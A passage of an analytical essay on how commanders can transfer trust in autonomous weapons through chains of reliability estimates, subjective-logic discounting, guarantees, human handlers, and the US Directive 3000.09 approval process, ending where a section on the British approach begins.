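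Shared design and software also make it easier to judge a machine by its type. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues studied how agents can infer a stranger's hidden qualities from visible signs of a category, as passengers do when they trust a bus driver they have never met. In their simulated medical setting, a dental operation requires a manual skill of 80 out of 100, but less skilled dentists have only 40 to 60, so knowing that someone is a dentist doesn't establish that they can do the operation. Two aircraft with the same design and software are presumably more alike than two dentists, so a pilot's experience with one is better evidence about the other.

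Their model assumes that visible signs are always reliable. But a software update can change how an aircraft behaves without changing its markings or model number, and an enemy may tamper with it. Ability, the part of trust that passes well between people, is therefore less stable in a machine. A machine's ability can also be very uneven, so the pilot may not know which successes are good evidence for the next mission. The pilot's skill at assigning strikes may be of little help in predicting how a program will fail, because it may fail in ways that no pilot would.

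So the question of motives is easier with a machine, but the commander needs much better evidence about its ability. That evidence has to cover the version in use and the conditions of the strike.

### Three links at 95 per cent

Suppose the commander wants at least a 0.9 chance that the strike will work. The pilot has to give the program the right task, the program has to assign a suitable aircraft, and the aircraft has to attack the right radar. The commander thinks each of them has a 0.95 chance of doing its part. If their failures are independent, the chances multiply:

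after two links: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

after three links: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

The strike meets the threshold if it depends on two links, but not if it depends on three. With three links, each would need a reliability of about 0.966 to meet it. With ten links at 0.95, the chance of success would be about 0.6.

These figures describe only how often each party does its part. Falcone and Castelfranchi mean something broader by a degree of trust, since they hold that people trust on the basis of a trustee's qualities and not just a statistical sample. Still, a commander who uses a threshold needs a number to compare with it, and multiplying reliabilities is the obvious way to get one for a chain.

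Multiplying the reliabilities of the links gives the chain's reliability only if their failures are independent. Suppose each of three links fails five times in 100 strikes. If no two failures fall in the same strike, 15 strikes go wrong, but if all three links fail in the same five strikes, only those five go wrong. So without independence, the chance of success can be anything from 0.85 to 0.95. The commander's threshold is in the middle of that range, so we can't tell whether the chain meets it from the reliability of each link alone.

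Failures in chains of software often coincide. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes how an early mistake spreads into both the code and the tests when a group of AI agents plans, writes and tests a program. Shared software also makes failures coincide. If the coordinating program and the aircraft use the same image recogniser, and it mistakes a harbour's navigation radar for a military one, both will fail in the same strike.

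Failures that coincide spoil fewer strikes in the chain than independent failures do, but they can make backups useless. Suppose either of two aircraft could destroy a radar, and each has a 0.95 chance of finding it. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one finds the radar is 0.9975. If both have the same flaw and fail on the same radars, the second aircraft adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.95.

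Shared software also weakens checks. If failures are independent, the pilot could raise the three-link chain to 0.9 by correcting about 95 per cent of the program's bad assignments. That would be hard for someone flying a fighter, and it is hopeless if the pilot's display depends on the same recogniser, because the display will show the same mistake.

The 0.95 figure may be wrong for every link at once. If all the figures came from exercises over empty coast, and each link's reliability falls to 0.85 near the harbour, the chain's chance of success is only about 0.61 with independent failures. This kind of error matters far more than whether the chain's chance of success was first put at 0.85 or 0.95.

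*Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses a simpler rule, in a logic where trust has levels. To join two links, its proof first lowers both to the level of the weaker one. Under a rule like this, a chain of links at the same level loses no trust, however long it gets. That may suit exact copies of one system, but not a strike in which every link can add a new failure.

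*NostrAgent* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, reduces trust sharply with each link. It multiplies the confidence ratings along a path, halves the result for every link, and ignores paths longer than four links. Three links at 0.95 would give a score of about 0.11. The halving is a default setting, not a measured rate, so the score doesn't estimate how often the third agent would fail. The main effect of the halving is to limit how far trust spreads. People may also lose more trust with each link than multiplication predicts. If someone sees a 1 per cent risk in trusting a friend, multiplication predicts a risk of about 2 per cent for that friend's friend, but *The transitivity of trust* suggests that the person would see a higher risk.

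### Discounting the pilot's advice

In the calculations above, the strike fails if the pilot fails. But the pilot might only be an adviser who has used the program and tells the commander how good it is. A bad adviser does not make the program worse. Multiplying reliabilities is wrong in this case because it treats every doubt about the pilot as a chance that the program will fail.

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed a method called subjective logic that avoids this. An opinion has three parts, belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. Uncertainty stands for missing evidence. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, show how to get an opinion from r good results and s bad ones:

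b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no results, uncertainty is 1. If the pilot has seen the program make 16 good assignments and 2 bad ones, the pilot's opinion of it is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10).

Now suppose the commander's opinion of the pilot as an adviser is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). To find what the commander should think of the program, Jøsang's usual rule discounts the pilot's opinion:

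b = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

d = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

u = 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

The commander's belief is 0.72, the same as multiplication would give. Multiplication would treat the remaining 0.28 as the chance of failure, but here disbelief is only 0.09, slightly lower than the pilot's own. The other 0.19 is uncertainty, because the commander's doubts about the pilot add to uncertainty, not disbelief. Converted back into results, the new opinion equals about 7.6 good assignments and 0.9 bad ones, so the 18 assignments the pilot watched count as about 8.5 for the commander.

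The difference is clearest when the commander completely distrusts the pilot's advice. The rule then gives (0, 0, 1), so the commander has learned nothing about the program. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a naïve alternative that amounts to multiplying reliabilities when nobody is uncertain. With this method, a source who is certain that the program is bad makes the commander equally certain, however little the commander trusts the source. A rival company could therefore ground a good aircraft by spreading a rumour. *NostrAgent* avoids this by recording only favourable ratings. That would be a poor choice for weapons, since a pilot who had seen an aircraft attack the wrong radar could withdraw a good rating but not record a bad one.

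The commander has to turn an opinion into a single number to compare it with a threshold. Jøsang's formula is b + a · u, where a is the base rate, the probability that the commander would assume without any evidence. If a is 0.5, the commander's figure for the program is 0.815. If a is 0.9, perhaps because most programs of this kind have worked well, the figure is 0.891, still below a threshold of 0.9. A commander who counts all uncertainty as failure gets 0.72. The choice of base rate matters more as the chain gets longer, because uncertainty grows with every adviser.

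### Disputes about the rule

The figure of 0.90 for the pilot has to measure how well the pilot judges programs. Falcone and Castelfranchi object that Jøsang's approach considers only whether an adviser is sincere, when even a perfectly sincere adviser may be unable to evaluate the thing in question. A commander could answer by including competence in the 0.90. But the calculation still gives 0.72 if the 0.90 comes from years of watching the pilot fly, and the 0.72 would then mean very little.

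What distrust of an adviser should mean is also debatable. Jøsang and his co-authors offer a second rule for an adviser who reliably says the opposite of what they believe. Under this rule, a bad report counts in the program's favour, but Jøsang and his co-authors doubt that this makes sense over more than two steps. A third rule uses the base rate for the adviser too. For example, a stranger in a town known for its honest people asks the first person they meet for a good mechanic. Under the usual rule, the stranger would learn nothing from the answer, which seems wrong.

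The third rule, however, can produce a belief of 0.99 in whatever the adviser is sure of when the base rate is 0.99 and there is no evidence about the adviser. Jøsang and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the rule to the last link. An air force that assumes all its pilots are good judges of software would run the same risk, because almost everyone could adopt one pilot's unsupported certainty.

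Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that the usual rule handles large amounts of evidence counter-intuitively. Suppose the pilot had seen 1,600 good assignments and 200 bad ones, a hundred times as many as before. After discounting, these would count for the commander as about 18 results, only twice as many as the smaller record did. Their replacement rule multiplies the number of results by a factor that depends on trust in the adviser. If the factor were 0.9, the 1,800 results would count as 1,620, and the commander's uncertainty would almost disappear.

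For weapons, the older rule may be safer on this point. If the commander suspects that the pilot can't tell a good assignment from a bad one, the commander should be as suspicious of 1,800 reports from that pilot as of 18.

Their other objection is harder to answer. On Monday and again on Tuesday, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, then reports to Alice, who has some doubts about him. If Bob combines his results before reporting, Alice's uncertainty is 0.449. If she discounts each day's report and then combines them, her uncertainty is 0.345, although the evidence is the same. The second method uses her opinion of Bob twice, as if it were two separate pieces of evidence. It would therefore make a pilot who reported every day seem more convincing than one who wrote a single report at the end of the exercise.

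Experiments are unlikely to settle which rule is correct. In *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015) acknowledge that researchers have no benchmark for comparing the rules, because transitive trust is a habit of people and animals with no clear counterpart elsewhere in nature. They also call the value of long chains debatable. Researchers still use discounting, however. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) includes it among its models of trust, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to neural networks. For the commander, its main benefit is probably that it distinguishes a belief that the program fails from a lack of information about the program.

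### Hearing the same evidence twice

A commander with several advisers can use subjective logic to combine their opinions. If the advisers have independent evidence, the method adds up the good and bad results they observed, and uncertainty falls. If they all saw the same events, it averages the results, so repeating a report adds nothing.

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope give the example of someone who asks several friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. They all say yes, but they all heard the same forecast, so asking one would have been enough. In a more elaborate case, which the paper calls mass hysteria, one person, A, has an opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and passes it to six others, who recommend it to one another without saying where it came from. Each person's opinion of the others as advisers is also (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The last person to hear, G, should discount A's opinion once and end up with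 (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). If G treats every route as independent evidence, the result is (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), which makes G more confident than A.

Six pilots in a squadron might each tell the commander that a weapon's program is good at assigning strikes, when all six had read the same report of one exercise. *NostrAgent*'s formula can count the same evidence more than once because it assumes that separate paths are independent. If every link is rated 0.95, adding a second three-link path would nearly double the score, from 0.11 to 0.20, even if both paths began with the same test.

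The remedy is to ask each adviser what they saw for themselves. Jøsang and his co-authors also give a rule for opinions that partly overlap, but it requires knowing how much they overlap, and they admit that dependence is difficult to identify. With shared software, the commander should also ask which version each pilot used. Eighteen assignments by each of four squadrons can be good evidence about one version of the program, but they cannot show that four aircraft running that version will make different mistakes.

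### Guarantees in place of trust

Clarke, Christianson and Xiao (2013), in *Trust*, propose extending trust through guarantees, so that no one has to trust a stranger's judgment of another stranger. They call this Trust\*. In one of their examples, Alice wants to email Carol, who doesn't know her. Carol trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Alice, so Bob guarantees to Carol that the message is not spam. If it is, Bob pays Carol a forfeit and claims one from Alice. He has to pay Carol whether or not Alice pays him. Alice may also pay Bob a commission. Even tiny forfeits would ruin a spammer who sends millions of messages.

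Every promise is between two parties who already know each other, so the chain can have any number of links. Christianson calls the result "genuinely transitive", unlike ordinary trust. This is possible because the guarantee transfers the risk without changing anyone's beliefs. Carol can act as if she trusted Alice without having any opinion of her.

But Carol's assurance is also weaker than trust. She can count on either a good message or a payment, and Bob may care little which. Clarke and colleagues point out that a guarantor might expect the service to fail and prefer the money. If Alice's forfeit to Bob is larger than Bob's to Carol, Bob has a reason to hope that Alice defaults. Giving Bob a commission instead of the right to collect Alice's forfeit removes that incentive. If he puts the chance of a default at p and the chance that Alice would then pay her forfeit f at q, a commission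 of p · q · f is worth as much to him on average. With a 5 per cent chance of default, an 80 per cent chance of payment and a forfeit of £1,000, the commission would be £40.

In the coastal strike, the aircraft's maker could give a guarantee to the pilot's squadron, and the squadron could give one to the commander. Guarantors ask for more when they see more risk, so the terms might be informative. If the squadron would guarantee the aircraft for little in return over empty coast but refuse to do so near the harbour, the commander would learn that it sees more risk there, which "we trust it" would not reveal. The commander would not need to know anything about the maker, or even who it was. Clarke and colleagues count this anonymity as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage for a commander who has to know which conditions the testers covered.

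A guarantee can cover a lost aircraft or a radar left standing. The people at the harbour are in a different position, because they are not part of the chain and nobody asked whether they accepted its terms. Paying the forfeit to an outsider could partly fix this. In another of Clarke and colleagues' examples, a guarantor pays a musician if an online shop fails to pass on the royalties. A squadron or a company could similarly promise to pay the families of anyone the aircraft killed by mistake.

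Carol can sensibly act as if she trusted Alice because, if Alice breaks her word, the forfeit leaves Carol about as well off as if Alice had kept it. Life insurers pay families after a death, but no payment can leave the person who died as well off as before. The guarantee therefore doesn't work as compensation for the person who bears the greatest risk.

A guarantee backed by a forfeit might still work as a deterrent. Clarke and colleagues allow forfeits other than money, including reputation. A company could lose its contract, and an approving office could lose the power to approve weapons. The aircraft and the program have nothing of their own to lose, so the chain of guarantees has to end with people or organisations. The forfeit also has to be large enough that preventing mistakes is cheaper for a company than paying for them. If every aircraft has the same flaw, many guarantees could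 fall due at once, and perhaps only a government could afford to pay them.

Enforcement would be harder than with email. Clarke and colleagues designed their scheme for settings without a referee everyone trusts. If Carol falsely reports every message as spam, Bob stops giving her guarantees or charges more for them. This works when the two sides have many small dealings and can learn from earlier ones. A fatal mistake at the harbour may happen only once. The commander would be entitled to claim the forfeit but, having ordered the strike, might prefer not to report that it killed the wrong people.

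## Trusting a machine through its handler

A chain of guarantees lets the commander act without knowing anything about the aircraft. In another proposal, one person in the unit gets to know the machine very well so that everyone else can depend on that person. Roff and Danks consider this as one of three changes that could give soldiers reasons-based trust in an autonomous weapon.

An armed force could give the weapon a specialised handler, as it does with military animals. It could train the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone understands what the weapons are and what they are for. Roff and Danks suggest it may need to do all three.

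Only the handler proposal depends mainly on trust transfer. In joint training, soldiers watch the machine themselves and build their own trust in it. Changes to how weapons are developed and bought could give soldiers first-hand grounds for trust, if they learn how the weapon works and then see it behave accordingly, or could leave them relying on the developers' word.

Direct trust is better where people can get it, but every soldier needs hours with the machine to develop it. Replacements will have missed those hours, and the commander in the coastal strike, who is at headquarters, would probably miss them too. A handler needs to do this only once for everyone, provided that the others can benefit from what the handler has learned.

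### Wood's argument for handlers

Wood makes the fullest case for handlers. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Trust does not require transparency, even between people.
2. Working dogs are opaque too, and sometimes act against their handlers' wishes, but soldiers still trust them in combat.
3. This trust rests on familiarity. A handler who knows a dog well can sense when something is off, and when conditions might make the dog misbehave.
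4. People can develop a similar feel for an opaque machine, as pilots and tank commanders do for their vehicles.
5. Therefore the people who direct such machines should be handlers instead of mere users, and should answer for what the machines do.

Wood wants handlers not only to operate the machine but also to be there while engineers train it, to learn what data it is trained on, and to try to trick or break it. They should also help find faults after a mission and have a say in any retraining. Officers would still give the orders, but a handler who thought a strike would put civilians at too much risk would have to stop it.

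His example of two Labradors shows why the training phase matters. Both will fetch an object when told to, but the one trained for hunting will bolt after it with little regard for obstacles, while the one trained to guide a blind person will first make sure its owner is safe. Someone who knew only that both dogs had passed a fetching test would not expect this difference.

Wood thinks handlers would also close the responsibility gap that worries Sparrow. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a British training card for defence project teams, similarly uses the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison with a dog owner, who answers for an unexpected attack. According to the card, there is never a problem about who is accountable in such cases. But in *Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) finds it unclear whether international law would hold anyone responsible if a military dog accidentally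 carried explosives under a school bus. An army can make handlers answerable under its own rules, but calling them handlers does not settle whether they could fairly be charged with war crimes.

### Child soldiers and centaurs

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers was about blame. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020) reports that the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu takes the comparison further. Liu argues that the crime of using child soldiers is partly that of putting "irresponsible entities" on the battlefield. Liu considers autonomous weapons irresponsible in the same sense, and so would ban them and punish whoever deploys them.

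Crootof replies that the ban on child soldiers exists mainly to protect children from war, and weapons need no such protection. Wood adds that frightened children are far less predictable than any weapon that could lawfully be used. The comparison is also little help to a unit deciding how far to trust a machine, because child soldiers should not be used at all.

The centaur, half human and half horse, is a more popular model among military writers. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes "centaur warfighting" as a team that combines a machine's precision with a person's awareness of the situation. Wood accepts that the model has helped people design better teams, but objects that a centaur is a single creature, so the image hides the possibility that the machine will do something its human partner did not intend. It also suggests the wrong kind of trust, since people don't trust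 a part of themselves in the way they trust a separate partner.

This objection is convincing for the coastal strike, where the aircraft chooses a radar while the pilot is busy elsewhere. A centaur is a better image for a pilot whose software steadies the aim. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss a third creature, the minotaur, whose bull's head on a human body stands for a team in which AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. If the coordinating program began telling the pilot where to fly, the pilot would be carrying out its decisions, and "handler" would be misleading.

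### Whether familiarity makes trust accurate

Much of Wood's case depends on familiarity. He points out that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. But this shows only that familiarity increases trust. Wood accepts that predicting an animal's behaviour takes some technical knowledge, and that owners are not always as good at it as psychologists. On the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow similarly says that people who grew up with digital technology may be used to it without understanding it well, and may have stopped noticing its faults.

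A handler's familiarity with a weapon can also mislead if training conditions differ from those in battle. Crootof recounts that Soviet trainers in the Second World War taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. They practised with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German ones ran on petrol. In battle, the dogs sought out the familiar smell of Soviet tanks. A handler who had watched these dogs succeed in every exercise would have known them well and still been in great danger from them.

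Dogs tend to show when something is wrong. *You Are Not My Handler!*, a study of nine detection dogs, reported that the more time the dogs spent distracted, the smaller the share of targets they found, with a correlation of −0.92. A handler can see that a dog is distracted and call it back. A tank commander's feel for the vehicle presumably comes from sounds and vibrations. But an aircraft's image recogniser that mistakes a navigation radar for a military one may give its answer as quickly and confidently as when it is right. A handler might still learn which kinds of harbour cause such errors, but the aircraft itself may give no warning when it is making one.

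Distance makes this harder. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016) prefers a comparison with the US Navy's dolphins and sea lions, which hunt for mines and recover objects in open water, out of their trainers' sight. The aircraft on the coast is more like one of these animals than a dog a few metres away. Its handler has to rely on their feel for it before it leaves, because they may not see it go wrong. But the Navy's animals are unarmed, so their trainers do not have to trust them to choose whom to attack.

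### Wood's own list of differences

Crootof calls animals the best analogy for autonomous weapons in many ways, since they act independently but cannot learn the laws of war or be guilty of breaking them. Wood presents the analogy only as a starting point and lists several ways machines differ from dogs.

Armed forces can network machines, so one error can spread to many weapons. Machines also fail for different reasons than dogs do. A dog may panic or go into a frenzy, while a machine may fail because of a programming error, bad training data, or an enemy who has jammed it or poisoned its data. A machine's mistake may reveal a fault in the whole system, whereas a dog's is usually specific to the situation. Handlers of machines therefore have to learn to look for different signs.

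Wood also expects people to see machines as agents to some extent, but less than they do dogs. He doubts that an AI system could be sincere, as a dog can, so handlers should expect less of the moral side of trust from it. He thinks armies should discourage handlers from becoming as attached to machines as they do to dogs, because a machine built to be lost in a person's place is of little use if nobody will risk it.

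These differences do not defeat the proposal, which only requires that someone know the machine well. But because errors could spread through a network, Wood wants the machine tied much more closely to its handler's actions than a dog needs to be. Military plans for large numbers of cheap drones may make this demanding condition hard to meet.

### When the handler is killed or replaced

A new handler is a serious problem for a dog team. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, the dogs found significantly fewer targets with an unfamiliar handler, and three of the nine did not work for that person at all. A dog handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a dog needs an "emotional connection", unlike a firearm, which fires the same for anybody.

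The coordinating program, like the firearm, will work the same way for a new handler, so the unit loses only the old handler's ability to interpret the machine's behaviour. That can still be a large loss. *Using Scent Detection Dogs in Conservation Settings* describes a search for jaguar and puma droppings in which two experienced teams were 81 per cent accurate, while half of what an inexperienced team collected came from other species. The dogs differed as well as the people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the handler's contribution. But according to the review, a handler who cannot recognise mistakes may reward them, and that concern would also apply to a weapon that keeps learning.

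Written notes can pass on some of what the previous handler knew. The card on accountability gaps gives the example of looking after a new neighbour's dog with only a note about its meals and favourite toy. You would be responsible if the dog bit someone, but the neighbour would share the blame for not mentioning that it hates postmen. If the previous handler has been killed, the new one can't ask them about anything the notes leave out.

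A defender of the proposal can reply that handovers work if people have time for them. In *Florida v. Harris*, a 2013 US Supreme Court case, a drug-detection dog called Aldo had first trained with another handler, and his new handler, Officer Wheetley, had trained with another dog. Aldo and Wheetley took a 40-hour course together and then practised for four hours a week. An army could also train two handlers for every machine from the start. If there is no second handler, the unit should probably restrict the machine to its simplest tasks until the replacement has learned to work with it.

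### When an update changes the machine overnight

A program's behaviour can change overnight in a way that a dog's character rarely does. Crootof sees this as an advantage, because engineers can rewrite an algorithm to restrict a weapon more tightly than anyone can restrict an animal. But an update can also make a handler's months of experience misleading. The handler may feel as confident as before, because the aircraft looks the same and responds to the same commands.

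The rest of the unit may be in a worse position than the handler, who at least knows about the update. The commander, for example, knows only that the handler has worked with the aircraft for a year.

Wood's proposal that handlers take part in repairs and retraining is a partial answer. A handler who has seen what the engineers changed in the software and why knows where to look for new problems. But this takes time, which the short update cycles Hegseth wants may not allow. If a new version arrives every two weeks and a handler needs three weeks to get to know it, no handler will be familiar with the version in use. The force would have to update less often or let each handler keep an older version until they had tested the new one, but neither would be possible when a dangerous fault needed an urgent fix.

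### One handler and hundreds of drones

A dog handler usually works with one dog, and what they learn about it may not apply to the next. Copies of a program are much more alike than dogs are. Wood suggests pairing a handler with a program and loading that program into aircraft or vehicles shortly before a mission. The handler's knowledge would then apply to every machine that ran it.

The handler's attention does not multiply in the same way. If 200 drones fly for an hour, a handler who divides the time equally has 18 seconds for each. Nobody could notice a problem in one drone and step in within that time, and if the program has a flaw, many drones may need attention at once. The handler could still usefully decide whether and where to launch, but any careful commander does much the same. Like Simpson's operator at the ship's gun, the handler could not fairly be blamed for missing one mistake.

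A defender of this kind of trust could propose limiting the number of machines per handler, or keeping the drones within a boundary the handler has chosen. The card on accountability gaps compares such a boundary to a walled exercise area for dogs. Inside a wall, however, people rely less on the handler's sense of how the dog will behave and more on nobody else being inside.

### When attachment biases the report

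In *Search Dog Handlers Show Positive Bias When Scoring Their Own Dog's Performance*, Clark, Sibbald and Rooney (2020) compared handlers' scores for their own dogs with scores from other handlers and from impartial raters, and found that handlers tended to be too generous. They also point out that handlers often work alone with their dogs. This makes a handler's judgment hard to check, even though the handler is best placed to judge the dog.

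A handler's expectations can affect how an animal or machine performs, as well as what the handler reports. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count by stamping its foot, was responding to small changes in the posture and faces of the people watching. According to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, a handler who expects to find something may linger in one spot, which the dog may take as a cue. Similarly, an aircraft's handler who expected a military radar on a headland might set a narrow search area there, and then treat whatever the aircraft found as confirmation.

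People do become attached to military robots. Wood cites news reports from 2009 about a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, carried a damaged robot to a repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood's answer is to pair handlers with a program instead of a particular vehicle, because the program survives when the vehicle is destroyed.

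This may stop soldiers from risking their lives for hardware, but the handler's report would still be biased, because the handler would now be attached to the program the commander wants evaluated. The better remedy is to have someone else score the tests and to keep the handler from knowing the right answers beforehand. Holding handlers accountable for failures might also make them more careful, though it gives them a reason to play down small mistakes.

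### Whether familiarity can be passed on

Even an unbiased handler may be unable to explain what they know. Wood writes that people familiar with a machine can be certain of what it will do without knowing why they are certain. Such a handler can tell the commander that the aircraft shouldn't fly today but can't offer a reason for the commander to examine. The commander learns the handler's conclusion but becomes no more familiar with the aircraft.

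The commander may need only the handler's conclusion about the aircraft. To rely on it, the commander has to know that the handler is a good judge of the aircraft, which the unit can test. Suppose the handler predicts before each of 200 exercises whether the aircraft will pick the right target, and it picks the wrong one in 20 of them. The handler warns against 30 of the flights, and 15 of those go wrong. Of the 170 flights the handler approves, only five go wrong, about 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent overall. The commander then has good evidence for trusting the aircraft when this handler approves it, in conditions like those of the exercises. Following the handler's advice would also have meant cancelling 15 flights that went well.

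The 3 per cent figure applies to the aircraft and the handler together. If the handler is asleep or out of contact, the figure for the commander returns to 10 per cent. The same is true for an allied squadron that borrows the aircraft without the handler, even if the commander sincerely recommends it. Testimony can therefore pass on the benefit of familiarity for one decision at a time, but the listener cannot keep that benefit for later decisions made alone.

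This is also less than the reasons-based trust that Roff and Danks wanted. The unit may have that kind of trust in the handler, whose values and training it knows, but its trust in the aircraft is still reliability-based, since it depends on how often the handler's predictions come true. Wood expects a good handler to know that the machine's behaviour is uncertain in untested conditions. The handler may help most there by refusing to launch it.

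The Supreme Court had to decide how far outsiders could trust the alerts of a drug dog named Aldo. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the justices gave more weight to controlled tests than to field records, because when a dog misses drugs in the field, usually nobody finds out. They also let defendants argue that a handler had cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. But a police search requires only a "fair probability" of finding something, and a strike near a harbour should require far more.

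Aldo had signalled twice at Harris's truck, and neither search found any drug he was trained to detect. The Court thought he had probably smelled traces on the door handle. It did not count this as a mistake, because a detection dog recognises an odour and not the drug itself. An aircraft that attacked the harbour's navigation radar might likewise have correctly detected a radar signal. If its handler logged only whether it found a signal, the flight would count as a success.

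## Trusting a machine through those who tested and approved it

Most commanders will have no handler to ask about an aircraft, so they will depend on the people who tested it, checked that it was lawful and approved it for use. Those people will not be at headquarters on the day of the strike, and the commander may never learn their names. The value of their approval depends on what each of them checked and what each accepted from someone else.

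### How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Nobody has to control the weapon throughout an attack, but whoever authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

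Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request input from the operator. An aircraft that reached the end of its stretch of coast without finding a radar should therefore turn back or request input from the pilot, rather than continue towards the harbour.

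The directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence. It calls on officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Wording like this is probably unavoidable, because any weapon that can fire carries some risk. But in the earlier example, the pilot needed a success rate above 87.5 per cent over the empty coast and above 97.5 per cent near the harbour. If officials accepted a 95 per cent success rate, the aircraft would be good enough for the coast but not for the harbour, and a commander who knew only that it had been approved could not tell where it was good enough to use.

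Most weapons that choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before fielding, the officials verify that the tests were realistic, that lawyers have completed their review, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

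The aircraft in the coastal strike would need both approvals. The table shows roughly what each person in the process vouches for. The last column is an inference from how the Department of Defense divides the work.

| Who | What they vouch for | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | How the aircraft performed in their trials | That missions will resemble the trials |
| Lawyers | That the aircraft is lawful when people use it as intended | The testers' results and the developers' description of its use |
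| Senior officials | That the testing, legal review, training and safeguards are adequate | The reports of the testers and lawyers |
| The regional command | That its forces use the aircraft as tested and approved | That the approval was sound |
| The pilot | That the aircraft suits this mission | Nearly everything above |

If all three officials read the same test report, their three signatures provide little more evidence than one would. They have different jobs, so one may notice a problem with training while another asks about the enemy's countermeasures. This makes the approval more thorough but adds no new observations of the aircraft.

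The legal review is also limited in scope. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many countries to review new weapons. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. A lawyer can conclude that an aircraft is capable of lawful use without concluding that every attack will be lawful. If the developers described a weapon for attacking isolated radars, the lawyer may never have considered whether it could lawfully be used in a harbour.

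An approval can also go out of date. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Smaller software changes need tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. If engineers make a small update to the aircraft every two weeks, after a year it might behave very differently from the version that officials approved. The directive handles this sensibly on paper, because it requires comparing each new version with the approved one rather than the previous one, but somebody has to keep making that comparison.

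### Exemptions, secrecy and missing staff

Some weapons don't need the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as a person supervises them and they target equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

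The coordinating program could also escape review because it may not count as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit the coastal strike, where an aircraft could pass every test and still attack the wrong target because an unreviewed program sent it to the harbour.

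Outsiders can learn little about the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss which weapons were in the process. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited. The Pentagon has a good reason to keep some details secret, because an enemy who knew where a weapon had failed its tests would know how to defeat it. That reason does not apply to the number of waivers or how often officials reject a weapon. An office's approval gives less assurance if it has never rejected a weapon, and the public cannot tell whether this office has.

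There may also be too few staff to do the work. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on a small news site, reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the 2027 budget request would also cut funding for the independent operational testing office by two-thirds. A weapon could then receive the same approvals as before after much less testing.

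### Revisions in 2026

In a June memorandum, the White House ordered an update to the directive by September 3, but the update does not appear to have come out. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews, which CSIS notes puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The White House defined some terms that bear on trust. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required "under given conditions". Robustness is its ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. An aircraft with a perfect record over empty coast is reliable there, but that record doesn't show whether it is robust. The memorandum calls for both, but reliability is much easier to show in a test report, because testers have to choose which conditions to test. It also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying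 AI, and calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. Liang describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June, which would make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would set up a central database of failures and near misses. The database may be the most useful provision for a distant commander, who could learn from it that another squadron's aircraft had nearly attacked a civilian transmitter. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and over the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive.

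### The British approach

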